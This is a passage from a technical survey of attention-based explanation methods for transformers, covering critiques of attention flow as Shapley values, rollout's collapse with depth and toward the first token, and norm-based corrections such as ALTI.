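### The claim that attention flows are Shapley values

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argued that attention flow avoids this drawback. They claimed to prove that flows are Shapley values when all the players come from the same layer, and that attention weights and rollout scores cannot be Shapley values of any game, except in degenerate cases. They therefore recommended that people who work with language models use attention flow alongside more traditional explanations.

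Their proof runs a maximum flow algorithm once on the whole graph and keeps the resulting flow fixed. The payoff of a coalition is the sum of the flows through its members. If a player leaves, the payoff falls by the flow through that player, and the flows through the others stay the same. A player therefore contributes the same amount whatever order the players join in, so its average contribution equals its flow.

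The argument is valid for this game, but it would work for any other set of numbers. For any scores x_1 to x_n, we can define a coalition's payoff as the sum of its members' scores. Each player then contributes exactly its own score, so the scores are the game's Shapley values. In "the key to the cabinets", the word lengths 3, 3, 2, 3 and 8 are the Shapley values of the game in which a coalition's payoff is its number of letters. They satisfy all four conditions but don't measure anything about how a model processes the phrase. Shapley values are informative about the model only if the payoff depends on the model's behavior, as it does when the payoff is the model's output with some tokens removed.

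Attention weights are also Shapley values if a coalition's payoff is the total attention its members receive in the full graph. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky reach the opposite conclusion because their proofs for weights and flows use different rules for removing a player. In the proof about weights, removing a player that attends to others removes its whole row of weights, which lowers the payoff by 1, and the attention it received goes to the remaining players. Every player's contribution is then either 1 or 0, which cannot match unequal attention weights. In the proof about flows, nothing moves to the remaining players.

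The claim about rollout has a further problem, because for a single output position, rollout is itself a maximum flow to the input tokens as a group. The output position sends out 1 unit, which is all its edges can carry. Each middle position receives at most 1 unit and divides it in proportion to its weights, so no edge exceeds its capacity. Each row of attention weights sums to 1, so everything that enters a middle position also leaves it. A maximum flow algorithm could therefore return the rollout scores, and by the proof about flows they would be Shapley values.

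Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that the result holds only when the payoff is the total flow. They say this total reflects the model's confidence but not whether its prediction is correct. But with a single output position the total is always 1, so it can't reflect confidence either.

### The objection from competing tokens

Metzger and colleagues objected that tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity further along the graph. In their example, a position attends to two tokens with a weight of 0.5 each, but the only edge from the next layer to that position also has a capacity of 0.5. Either token alone can have a flow of 0.5, but the two together can have only 0.5 in total. What one token adds therefore depends on whether the other is already present, which the proof by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky rules out. A single maximum flow could also assign all 0.5 to one token and nothing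 to the other, although the two have identical connections, so Metzger and colleagues concluded that the scores may violate symmetry.

Whether they do depends on how one defines the payoff. If one recalculates the maximum flow for each coalition, each token alone has a payoff of 0.5, and so does the pair. Symmetry then requires equal scores, so each token's Shapley value is 0.25. If the payoff is instead the sum of flows from one fixed solution, the two tokens contribute different amounts by definition, and symmetry holds only because the payoff already includes that solution's arbitrary division of the flow.

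To avoid the problem, Metzger and colleagues went back to computing a separate maximum flow for each token and defined a coalition's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. In their example, both tokens score 0.5. The scores are again Shapley values of an additive game, a result Metzger and colleagues call trivial. The pair's payoff is now 1.0, twice the flow the graph can carry to the two tokens together.

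### Different maximum flows from one graph

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht raised a more general objection to Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's proof. A graph can have many maximum flows that divide the same total differently among the tokens. The differences can be large in the three-token graph, where all three tokens in a joint flow share the 1 unit that leaves the output position.

| Calculation | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Total |
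|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate maximum flows | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 1.65 |
| Joint flow A | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Joint flow B | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Rollout, also a maximum joint flow | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 1 |

In flow A, position 2 sends 0.3 to token 1 and 0.1 to token 2, whereas in flow B it sends all 0.4 to token 2. Both flows stay within every capacity and carry the maximum total. Any weighted average of the two is also a maximum flow, so there are infinitely many, and which one a user gets depends on the algorithm.

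This undermines one of the uses that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proposed. They suggested that if a token has zero flow in one layer but some flow in the layer below, the model must already have extracted all the token's information about the answer. Token 1 has zero flow in flow B but 0.45 in flow A, even though the weights are the same.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht found such differences in practice. They built each graph twice, once with the edges running from input to output and once with the edges reversed. Reversing the edges does not change the maximum total flow, but the algorithm returned different flows for the two versions at every combination of text length and number of layers they tried. The token scores also differed for every sentence they tested.

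They conclude that the scores are not Shapley values, because Shapley values are unique. More precisely, each maximum flow defines its own additive game with unique Shapley values, and the method doesn't determine which game to use. They also say that the scores are not well defined, which is accurate.

The objection doesn't apply to attention flow as Abnar and Zuidema defined it. They calculate a separate maximum flow for each token and use only its value, which is unique even when several different flows achieve it. The problem arises when all the tokens' scores have to come from one joint flow.

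One could also get unique scores by recalculating the joint maximum flow for every coalition of tokens. In the three-token example, the payoffs are 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 for the single tokens, 0.65 for tokens 1 and 2 together, and 1 for every other coalition. The Shapley values are 0.225, 0.275 and 0.50. This game accounts for competition between tokens and is not additive, but it requires a maximum flow for each of the 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty coalitions. The scores would still describe only the attention graph, since the payoff does not involve the model's output.

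### Generalized Attention Flow

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht kept the joint flow and added a rule for choosing among the solutions. Their graph has an extra source connected to all positions in the final layer and an extra target connected to all input tokens. Instead of maximising only the total flow F, they maximise

F + μ Σ_e [log f_e + log(u_e − f_e)]

where f_e is the flow on edge e, u_e is the edge's capacity and μ is a small positive number. The sum is called a log barrier. Each logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the flow on an edge approaches zero or its full capacity, so the best solution uses every edge partly. The solution is unique because the barrier is strictly concave: if two different flows were equally good, their average would be better than either. As μ approaches zero, the solution approaches a true maximum flow.

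The barrier also prevents the unequal treatment in the example by Metzger and colleagues. If two tokens with identical connections got different scores, swapping them would give a different solution that was equally good. With the barrier, only one solution can be the best, so the two tokens must get the same score.

For the three-token graph, a vanishingly small barrier on the attention edges gives scores of about 0.21, 0.29 and 0.50. Other rules also give unique scores. For example, choosing the maximum flow with the smallest sum of squared edge flows gives 0.275, 0.275 and 0.45, so tokens 1 and 2 tie. The relative importance of the tokens can therefore depend on the choice of penalty, which has no basis in how the model works.

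Azarkhalili and Libbrecht present a theorem that the new scores are Shapley values and therefore satisfy the four conditions. Their proof uses the same fixed flow and additive payoff as the proof they criticise. The barrier makes the scores well defined, but the Shapley property still guarantees as little as it did before.

Their change to the capacities may matter more. They define three versions, each averaged over the heads of a layer:

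- **Attention Flow (AF)** uses the attention weights.
- **Attention Grad Flow (GF)** uses the gradient of the model's output with respect to each attention weight, with negative values set to zero.
- **Attention × Attention Grad Flow (AGF)** multiplies each weight by its gradient and sets negative results to zero.

Like the gradient-based versions of rollout, GF and AGF depend on which output the user asks about. They also correct a weakness of the joint graph, in which AF includes flow from every position in the final layer even though a classifier usually reads only one. The final layer's attention weights at the other positions do not affect the output, so their gradients are zero and GF and AGF give those edges no capacity.

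Setting negative values to zero discards evidence against an answer. If two heads both give an edge a weight of 0.4, with gradients of 2 and −2, their effects on the output cancel, at least for small changes, but AGF still gives the edge a capacity of 0.4, the average of 0.8 and 0. None of the three formulas includes the residual edge that Abnar and Zuidema added, so a token's own previous state counts only to the extent that the token attends to itself.

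Azarkhalili and Libbrecht illustrate the difference with the sentence "although this dog is not cute, it is very smart", which their model classified as positive. AF spread its scores almost evenly over the words, while GF and AGF gave high scores to "cute" and "smart". AGF also generally did better than AF in their benchmarks. All three took about 2.3 seconds on this sentence, so the maximum flow calculation remained slow whichever capacities they used. The later *PR-XAI* (Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht, 2026) kept the combination of attention weights and gradients but scored tokens with PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages by their links.

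## What happens to rollout as layers accumulate

As a model gets deeper, the rows of its rollout matrix usually become more alike, until every output position has nearly the same token scores. In models with a causal mask, the scores also shift towards the first token. Both effects come from multiplying many row-stochastic matrices, and they can appear even when the attention weights don't depend on the text.

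### Why the rows become alike

Each row of A_2A_1 is a weighted average of the rows of A_1, with weights taken from A_2. An average lies between the largest and smallest of the numbers it combines, so within each column the largest entry can't rise from one layer to the next and the smallest can't fall. The gap between them closes unless the attention pattern keeps some tokens from mixing.

The layer-1 matrix in the three-token example has the rows [0.9, 0.1, 0], [0.3, 0.6, 0.1] and [0.1, 0.1, 0.8]. If every layer used this matrix, the rollout rows after ten layers would be [0.72, 0.20, 0.08], [0.68, 0.20, 0.12] and [0.61, 0.20, 0.19]. Position 3's weight on its own token would fall from 0.80 after one layer to 0.19 after ten, while its weight on token 1 would rise from 0.10 to 0.61. After ten layers, token 1 would have the largest weight and token 3 the smallest in all three rows.

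The contraction coefficient, which the mathematician Roland Dobrushin introduced in the 1950s, measures how different the rows still are. For a row-stochastic matrix P it is

κ(P) = ½ max_{i,k} Σ_j |P_ij − P_kj|

κ is the share of weight that would have to move to turn one row into another, measured for the two rows that differ most. It is 0 when all rows are equal and 1 when at least two rows give weight to no common token. In the example, rows 1 and 3 differ most, so κ = ½(0.8 + 0 + 0.8) = 0.8.

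The coefficient of a product is at most the product of the coefficients, that is, κ(A_2A_1) ≤ κ(A_2)κ(A_1). If every layer has a coefficient of at most 0.8, the coefficient of the ten-layer product is at most 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. The repeated matrix above reaches this bound.

### The theorem and the study of age prediction

In *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) apply the coefficient to rollout. Let v be the average of the rows of a rollout matrix R, so that each entry of v is a column sum of R divided by the number of tokens d. They prove that if v replaces every row of R, the total change in the row that changes most is at least κ(R) and at most 2κ(R)(d − 1)/d. When κ(R) is small, R is therefore close to a matrix in which every row is v, the normalised column sums.

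They do not claim that the underlying mathematics is new, since it comes from the theory of Markov chains. They also point out that one cannot infer the shape of the common row from a small coefficient. κ is 0 whether every row spreads its weight evenly over all tokens or puts it all on the first token.

To see what happens in trained models, the researchers built tabular transformers, in which each token stands for one variable in a table instead of a word. The models predicted a person's age from 72 blood and clinical measurements, such as glucose and albumin. The training set had 12,744 people and the test set had 1,594. The models had between 3 and 20 layers, with four heads per layer, and the researchers trained each depth from three random starting points. They calculated rollout for every person in the test set and averaged the matrices.

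The table gives the average coefficient at each depth and R², the share of the variation in age that the model predicted. The last column is explained below.

| Layers | R² | Measured coefficient | 0.5^L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.694 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.698 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 0.687 | 0.012 | 0.0078 |
| 9 | 0.687 | 0.0029 | 0.0020 |
| 11 | 0.692 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 |
| 13 | 0.687 | 0.00019 | 0.00012 |
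| 15 | 0.686 | 0.000054 | 0.000031 |
| 17 | 0.691 | 0.000014 | 0.0000076 |
| 20 | 0.689 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 |

The coefficient fell by a factor of more than 100,000 while R² stayed near 0.69, so its size did not indicate how well these models predicted age. Biccari and colleagues repeated the experiment on a synthetic table of 18 variables that they generated with ChatGPT. The coefficient again fell quickly with depth while accuracy barely changed, though they present this only as an illustration.

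### Trained and untrained profiles

Biccari and colleagues also compared the common row v in trained and randomly initialised models by summing the absolute differences between v and a uniform row. The total was about 0.018 at every depth for untrained models and between 0.13 and 0.16 for trained ones. Training therefore made v less even, but only modestly. With a total of 0.15, moving 7.5% of the weight would make v uniform.

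The variable rankings were fairly stable, with rank correlations of roughly 0.65 to 0.80 between training runs from different starting points. Rankings from GradientExplainer, which uses gradients to approximate Shapley values, were more stable.

The two methods partly agreed about which variables mattered most. On average, they shared 50% to 78% of their six highest-ranked variables, depending on depth, well above the roughly 8% expected from two random selections of six from 72. Across all 72 variables, however, the rank correlation was close to zero. The agreement at the top also depends on the choice of six as the cut-off, and two methods can agree without either being right. Biccari and colleagues did not test whether altering the highly ranked variables changed the predictions, and they do not claim that rollout explains the predictions.

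### How much the fixed residual share could explain

Biccari and colleagues do not calculate the coefficient that the fixed residual share would produce if a model's attention didn't distinguish between positions, but the calculation is simple.

Suppose that in each layer all rows of the attention matrix are the same row w_l, and let r be the residual share. The adjusted matrix is then

A_l = rI + (1 − r)1w_lᵀ

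where 1 is a column of ones, so that 1w_lᵀ is a matrix with w_l in every row. Multiplying two such layers gives

A_2A_1 = r²I + 1[(1 − r)w_1 + r(1 − r)w_2]ᵀ

The second term is the same in every row, so it cancels when we subtract one row from another. Rows i and k then differ only in columns i and k, by r² in each, so κ = ½(r² + r²) = r². Each further layer multiplies this difference by r, so after L layers κ is exactly r^L.

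The last column of the table gives this value for r = 0.5. The measured coefficients are 1.4 to 1.8 times as large. The rates of decline match more closely, since between the 3-layer and 20-layer models the measured coefficient was multiplied by an average of 0.504 per additional layer, compared with 0.5 in the calculation. The fixed share could therefore account for nearly all of the decay rate, provided that the attention rows within each layer were already similar.

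That condition matters because a residual share causes no contraction by itself. If every token attended only to itself, each adjusted matrix would be the identity and κ would stay at 1 at any depth. Attention mixes information across tokens, and the residual share limits how much one layer can mix. Biccari and colleagues prove a lower bound on a single layer's coefficient. With 72 tokens and a residual share of one half, the bound is 0.493, whatever the attention weights are.

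Several layers together can still contract faster than r^L. In a four-token example, tokens 1 and 2 attend only to each other in layer 1, as do tokens 3 and 4. In layer 2, the pairs are 1 and 3, and 2 and 4. With a residual share of one half, every position then has a quarter of its weight on every token, so κ is 0 after two layers, whereas the formula gives 0.25. The formula describes one kind of attention pattern, and a close match does not prove that the trained models had that pattern.

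The result is also sensitive to r. With identical attention rows, the coefficient after 20 layers would be 0.012 for r = 0.8 but 0.00000095 for r = 0.5, so an extremely small coefficient is partly due to choosing r = 0.5.

Measuring the coefficient in untrained models would be an obvious control, but Biccari and colleagues compared only the profiles of trained and untrained models. They acknowledge that their measurements do not show how much training contributed to the contraction. The untrained profiles were nearly uniform, which suggests that attention in those models was nearly uniform too. If so, the untrained models' coefficients would also be close to 0.5^L, and the decay would not be evidence of learning.

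### Why the upper layers stop mattering

By the same algebra, lower layers contribute more to the common row. In the two-layer product, w_1 has weight 1 − r and w_2 has weight r(1 − r). In general, layer l has weight r^(l−1)(1 − r). With r = 1/2, the lowest layer contributes 50% of the total weight, the next 25% and the third 12.5%. In a 20-layer model with the same r, the top ten layers together contribute less than 0.1%.

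This doesn't depend on the attention rows being exactly identical. Once the lower layers have made the rollout rows nearly equal, the next layer can only average nearly equal rows, so its attention weights barely affect the result. This is consistent with the untrained models, whose profiles' distance from uniform was 0.018272, to six decimal places, at every depth from 9 to 20 layers.

A rollout map of a deep model can look stable because it depends almost entirely on the first few layers. If a model retrieves the relevant fact in layer 15, the rollout matrix may hardly change.

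### The drift towards the first token

In a decoder, we can predict much of the common row without running the model. In the random-walk view of rollout, a causal mask lets the walk only stay where it is or move to an earlier position, so a walk that reaches the first token stays there. Since softmax gives every permitted edge some weight, a long enough walk almost always ends at the first token.

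Suppose each of three tokens attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, and the residual share is one half. The adjusted rows are [1, 0, 0], [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.17, 0.17, 0.67]. The table shows the third token's rollout row as layers accumulate.

| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| 2 | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| 6 | 73% | 18% | 9% |
| 12 | 94% | 5% | 1% |

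The first token's share after L layers is 1 − 2(3/4)^L + (2/3)^L. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives a general formula for uniform causal attention with any number of tokens and any residual share, and that formula gives the same values.

No layer in this example contains an attention sink. Token 3 attends equally to all three tokens, yet token 1 ends up with 94% of the rollout score. A high rollout score for a decoder's first token is therefore not evidence that any head has a sink.

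Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove a more general result for attention matrices that vary with the text. They assume that the model's weights stay bounded, which keeps every permitted attention weight above some minimum, and they leave out residual connections. As the number of layers grows, the product of the attention matrices then converges to a matrix with all of each row's weight on the first token.

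Their explanation uses the graph of permitted attention edges. A centre node is a token that every other token can reach by following these edges, directly or through intermediates. Under a causal mask, the first token is the only centre node. A sliding window lets each token read only a fixed number of preceding tokens, but the first token is still the only centre node. The weight therefore still converges to the first token, but more slowly. Under a prefix mask, all tokens can read the first K tokens, and those K can read one another. The weight converges to the K tokens as a group, and each of them keeps a share.

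Wu and colleagues connect this to attention sinks. Gu and colleagues had found sinks on the first token of the whole text when they used a sliding window, and on all the prefix tokens when they used a prefix mask. These locations match the centre nodes. However, a sink is a large weight within one layer, while the theorem describes a product over many layers. The three-token example shows that the behaviour the theorem describes can occur without a sink. The match suggests, but doesn't establish, that the graph causes heads to form sinks.

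### Position encodings and residual connections

Models also have mechanisms that favour nearby tokens and work against the drift. ALiBi, for example, subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. Attention within a layer therefore falls exponentially with distance, but the number of paths to a distant token increases across layers. Wu and colleagues calculate that the combined weight peaks about t/(e^m − 1) positions back, where t is the depth and m is the strength of the penalty. With m = 0.5, the peak is about 18 positions back at a depth of 12 and 37 at a depth of 24. Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which most current language models use, has a similar but weaker effect.

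They tested these predictions on small attention-only networks that had to find the label of an item among eight labelled examples. Although the training data did not favour any position, deeper networks were more accurate when the answer came early in the sequence than when it came later. Both position encodings reduced this bias.

Large pretrained models don't show the complete collapse that the theorem predicts for unlimited depth. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute the difference to residual connections whose strength varies between layers. Let λ_l be the share of layer l that comes from attention and 1 − λ_l the residual share. Under assumptions like those of Wu and colleagues, they prove that rollout collapses onto the first token if the sum of λ_l over all layers grows without limit, but that later tokens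 keep some weight at any depth if the sum stays finite.

Standard rollout uses a fixed residual share of one half, which adds 0.5 to the sum in every layer, so it must collapse. Rollout with a fixed share of 0.9 or 0.99 must also collapse, but it takes more layers. Because real models have a finite number of layers, the theorem shows how the share affects how quickly rollout collapses, but not whether it has collapsed in a particular model.

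Herasimchyk and colleagues then estimated a separate share for each layer from the model's computations and compared the resulting profiles with the measured influence of each position. The distance they used reflects how far along the text one profile's weight must move to match the other. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, the average distance was 0.62 for attention-only products, which leave out the residual connection, and 0.09 for rollout with the estimated shares. Rollout with a fixed share of one half did about as badly as attention-only products.

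The profiles with estimated shares were often U-shaped, with values high for the first and last tokens and low in between. This resembles the known tendency of language models to use information in the middle of a long text less well. Chowdhury found a U-shape even before training, in a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights, given a text of 2,048 tokens. The shape was almost the same with RoPE switched off, so it did not come from the position encoding.

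Chowdhury argues that Herasimchyk and colleagues cannot fully separate architecture from learning, because they take their residual shares from trained models. But Chowdhury's own theory uses the same share, r, in every layer, and its peak at the last token depends heavily on r. The path that follows the residual edge through all L layers has weight r^L. With 24 layers, this is 0.29 for r = 0.95 but only 0.00000006 for r = 0.5, the value used in standard rollout. Standard rollout of a deep decoder therefore assigns almost nothing to the last token's direct path, which may be why it fitted the measured profiles so badly.

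### Correcting for the mask

For decoders, Abnar and Zuidema recommended normalising by the "receptive field", the set of positions a token can read. They did not give a formula for this correction or test it.

To apply this idea, one can divide each token's rollout score by the score it would get from uniform attention under the same mask. In the three-token example with two layers, the baseline is [0.32, 0.24, 0.44]. If a model's rollout row were [0.30, 0.40, 0.30], the ratios would be 0.94, 1.69 and 0.68. Token 2 would stand out more clearly because its score is much higher than its baseline.

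The correction becomes unreliable with depth. After 12 layers, the baseline for token 3 is 0.008, so raising its rollout score by only 0.008 would double its ratio. In longer texts most tokens have tiny baselines, so small differences in attention could produce large differences in the corrected scores.

It is also unclear whether the whole bias should be removed. Chowdhury measured how strongly the final hidden state responds to changes at each position and found that early tokens did have more influence. Dividing by a uniform baseline removes this real influence along with any error from the fixed residual share. The corrected scores show only which tokens received more weight than expected for their position.

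### Rank collapse of the hidden states

The convergence of rollout rows is different from rank collapse, in which the hidden states become alike. If every token has the same vector, the matrix of hidden states has rank one, and the model can no longer distinguish between positions. A single head can also degenerate into a nearly fixed attention pattern, which is a separate problem.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* that hidden states collapse extremely quickly, becoming nearly identical, in a network made only of attention layers. They showed that the hidden states' distance from being identical after each layer is at most a constant times the cube of the distance before it. If the constant is 1 and the distance starts at 0.5, it is at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. The bound guarantees collapse only when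 the model's weights and the starting distance are small enough, but collapse occurred more widely in their experiments.

The cubing comes from feedback between the hidden states and the attention weights. Tokens with similar vectors have similar queries and keys, which makes the rows of the attention matrix similar. Averaging with those rows brings the token vectors closer together, so the next layer's queries and keys are even more similar. Rollout has no such feedback because it takes the attention matrices as given. With a fixed residual share and identical attention rows, its coefficient shrinks by the same factor in every layer.

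Residual connections counteract the collapse because they include a path that skips every attention layer and preserves the original differences between tokens. Dong and colleagues ran BERT, ALBERT and XLNet on passages from Wikipedia biographies. When they removed the residual connections, the hidden states quickly became alike. According to their theory, feed-forward blocks can also slow the collapse by amplifying small differences. They did not see this effect after removing the residual connections from the trained models, but the removal also gave the feed-forward blocks inputs unlike any in training.

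In rollout, the path that follows the residual connection through all L layers has a weight of only 0.5^L, while a real residual connection adds each layer's input at full strength. Nearly identical rollout rows therefore do not imply nearly identical hidden states. Brunner and colleagues could identify most input tokens from BERT's last hidden states, which would be impossible after a complete rank collapse.

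Dong and colleagues also tested how much paths of different lengths contribute to a model's answers. They trained small six-layer transformers to memorise labels, sort letters and find the outer points of a set, then ran only the paths that passed through a given number of attention heads. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. In a six-layer model, standard rollout gives 9% of the weight to paths with exactly one attention hop and 89% to paths with two or more. If the result holds for larger models, rollout puts most of its weight on the paths that contribute least.

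Later work suggests that residual connections do not always keep hidden states distinct. Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, trained the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium from scratch. At layers 12 and 24, the most common cosine similarity between token vectors was close to 1, which means that many vectors pointed in almost the same direction. When they made each attention layer use a running average of the scores from earlier layers, the similarities fell and perplexity improved from 20.85 to 19.61. The change also affected the attention weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new weights or the lower similarity improved the predictions. Small differences between vectors can also remain useful when their cosine similarity is high.

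In *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers*, Liu, Yiu and colleagues (2026) study models that process graphs such as molecules, with a token for each atom. They argue that requiring attention weights to sum to 1 causes the problem by forcing every layer to add some smoothing, which residual connections slow but do not stop. They added a gate that can reduce a head's output towards zero after the averaging. At 16 layers, the gated model kept 73% of the initial diversity of its hidden states, compared with 51% without the gate.

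The gate does not appear in the attention matrix, whose rows still sum to 1. Two models with the same attention weights would therefore have the same rollout and contraction coefficient, even if the hidden states converged in one because its gates were open and stayed apart in the other because its gates were closed.

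## Replacing raw attention weights with better estimates of influence

Suppose a position attends to token A with a weight of 0.8 and to token B with a weight of 0.2. Token A's value vector is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, and token B's is (3, 4), which has length 5. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the results, so A contributes a vector of length 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and B contributes one of length 0.2 × 5 = 1.0. Both vectors point in the same direction, so the output has length 1.4, and B supplies 71% of it even though A has four times the weight.

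Rollout and attention flow would still give A the stronger edge. Researchers have proposed several methods that keep the graph but use edge weights closer to what each token contributes. They tested most of these methods between 2020 and 2023 on BERT and similar encoders, which are very small by current standards, so the results don't show how the methods would rank on today's large decoders.

### Vector lengths instead of weights

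Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output for position i as a weighted sum:

y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j),  f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O

One estimate of token j's influence on position i is the length of the vector it contributes, ‖α_ij f(x_j)‖, where α_ij is the attention weight, x_j is token j's incoming hidden state, and f turns that state into the vector the head would add if the weight were 1. For a layer with several heads, the estimate is the length of the sum of the token's vectors from all the heads. Unlike averaging the attention weights, this gives little weight to a head with a small output and lets opposite vectors from two heads cancel out.

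Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. For a typical head, the length of f(x) varied by about 22% around its average. The correction matters most for the separator tokens, which receive very large weights. The more attention a separator received, the shorter its f(x) tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with only −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

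BERT therefore takes little information from the separators despite attending to them heavily. This supports the view that attention sinks absorb attention a head does not need, and matches the small value vectors that Gu and colleagues found for the first token in Llama 3 8B. BERT also discounts common words by giving them shorter vectors. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), whereas attention weight was almost unrelated to word frequency (0.06).

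Length does not measure direction. If B's value vector were (−3, −4), the two contributions would still have lengths of 0.4 and 1.0, but the output would have a length of only 0.6, because A's contribution would cancel part of B's.

### The measured residual share

In 2021 the same team extended the calculation to the residual connection and the layer normalisation that follows it, in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies by learned scales. If y is the vector before normalisation and y_j is the part of it that comes from token j, the corresponding part of the result is

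g(y_j) = γ (y_j − m(y_j)) / s(y)

where m is the mean, s(y) is the standard deviation of the whole vector and γ holds the learned scales. These parts add up exactly to the normalised vector, apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the text.

This lets us measure how much each position takes from other tokens. The mixing ratio is the length of the other tokens' combined contribution, divided by the sum of that length and the length of the contribution from the position's own previous state. The table gives the average ratio for two encoders, according to what the calculation includes.

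| Included in the calculation | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention weights and value vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights and a fixed residual share of one half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Value vectors and actual residual vectors | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Value vectors, residual vectors and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The third row is the assumption behind standard rollout, which overstates mixing in these models by a factor of more than two. The difference compounds across layers. If every layer of BERT-base had the average ratio, the path that stays at one position through all 12 layers would have a weight of 0.812¹², or about 8%. Under standard rollout's ratio, it would have a weight of 0.514¹², or about 0.03%. The higher figure is much closer to the 10.7% that Brunner and colleagues estimated for a token's contribution to its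 own final state, although they used gradients and counted every path back to the token.

Ratios in BERT-base ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%, so no single corrected share would fit every position. Masked positions, whose rows a user of rollout would read, took in relatively large amounts of context in the middle and later layers. The average ratio also varied with model size, from 37% in BERT-tiny to 15% in BERT-large.

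The low ratios help explain why Brunner and colleagues could match most of BERT's hidden states to their own input tokens, a property they call token identifiability. They also found that a vector's angle carries most of this identity information, which a measure based on length ignores.

These figures come from models that normalise after each addition. Most large language models now leave the running sum unnormalised, so the same shares may not apply. Herasimchyk and colleagues' more recent evidence also supports estimating a share for each layer, but it concerns broad patterns over positions rather than which words matter.

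### Effective attention

Different attention weights can produce exactly the same output. Suppose the value vectors of three tokens are the numbers 1, 2 and 3. Weights of [0.2, 0.6, 0.2] give an output of 2, and so do weights of [0.4, 0.2, 0.4]. Someone reading the weights would think token 2 mattered most in the first case and least in the second, yet the rest of the model receives the same output in both.

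Brunner and colleagues prove that a head's attention weights can always be changed without changing its output when a text is sufficiently longer than the head's dimension. If T holds the vectors f(x_j) as its rows, adding à to the attention matrix leaves the output the same whenever ÃT = 0. With n tokens and value vectors of d_v numbers, T has a rank of at most d_v, so there are at least n − d_v independent directions in which to change a row of weights. Keeping the row's sum at 1 removes at most one of them. All softmax weights are positive, so a small enough change in any remaining direction keeps them positive. BERT's heads have d_v = 64, which leaves at least 63 such directions for a text of 128 tokens.

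Their remedy, effective attention, removes the part of each row that has no effect:

A⊥ = A − (projection of A onto the left null space of T)

The left null space contains every row vector that gives zero when multiplied by T. In the example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, [0.14, 0.29, 0.43], which sums to 0.86. In other cases some entries are negative. Multiplying such matrices across layers would no longer give shares of a whole. Brunner and colleagues use effective attention only to study heads within a layer.

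In BERT, raw and effective attention became less correlated as texts grew longer. The peak in raw attention on separators in the middle layers disappeared in effective attention, consistent with the result from vector lengths.

The proof covers only how a head uses its weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) also considers how the head produces them from queries and keys, and finds that identifiability depends heavily on the size of the key vectors. The head may be unable to produce an alternative set of weights that would give the same output. In any case, the weights a model actually used can be recorded. The proof's practical lesson is that part of a large weight may have no effect.

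### ALTI and GlobEnc

Two methods from 2022 put corrected edges back into rollout. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, introduce ALTI, short for Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions. They begin with the same decomposition of attention, residual connection and first normalisation, which gives a vector T_ij for what token j contributes to position i's output y_i. Instead of measuring how long T_ij is, they measure how close it is to the output:

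c_ij = max(0, ‖y_i‖₁ − ‖y_i − T_ij‖₁) / Σ_k max(0, ‖y_i‖₁ − ‖y_i − T_ik‖₁)

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. It is less sensitive than Euclidean length to the few entries that take extremely large values in many models. Each row of c_ij sums to 1, so these matrices can replace the adjusted attention matrices in rollout. Rollout then doesn't need an added identity matrix, because T_ii already includes the residual connection.

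Suppose two tokens contribute (4, 0) and (−1, 1), so the output is (3, 1). ALTI calculates each token's closeness by subtracting the L1 distance between its contribution and the output from the output's L1 norm, which is 4. The distances are 2 and 4, so the closeness values are 2 and 0. ALTI therefore assigns the first token 100% of the credit, while Euclidean vector lengths would assign it 74%. Yet the second token supplies all of the output's second entry and reduces the first from 4 to 3. Because ALTI sets negative closeness to zero, it discards many of the contributions that push against the rest.

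Even so, closeness worked better than length in the tests by Ferrando and colleagues. When they removed the highest-scoring tokens from short film reviews, the probability of BERT's original answer fell by an average of 0.30 with closeness and 0.13 with length, using Euclidean distance for both. Measuring closeness by absolute differences instead raised the drop only slightly, to 0.32. ALTI's scores also agreed more closely than gradient-based scores across ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. This agreement is weak evidence by itself, because rollout scores can be stable without being accurate.

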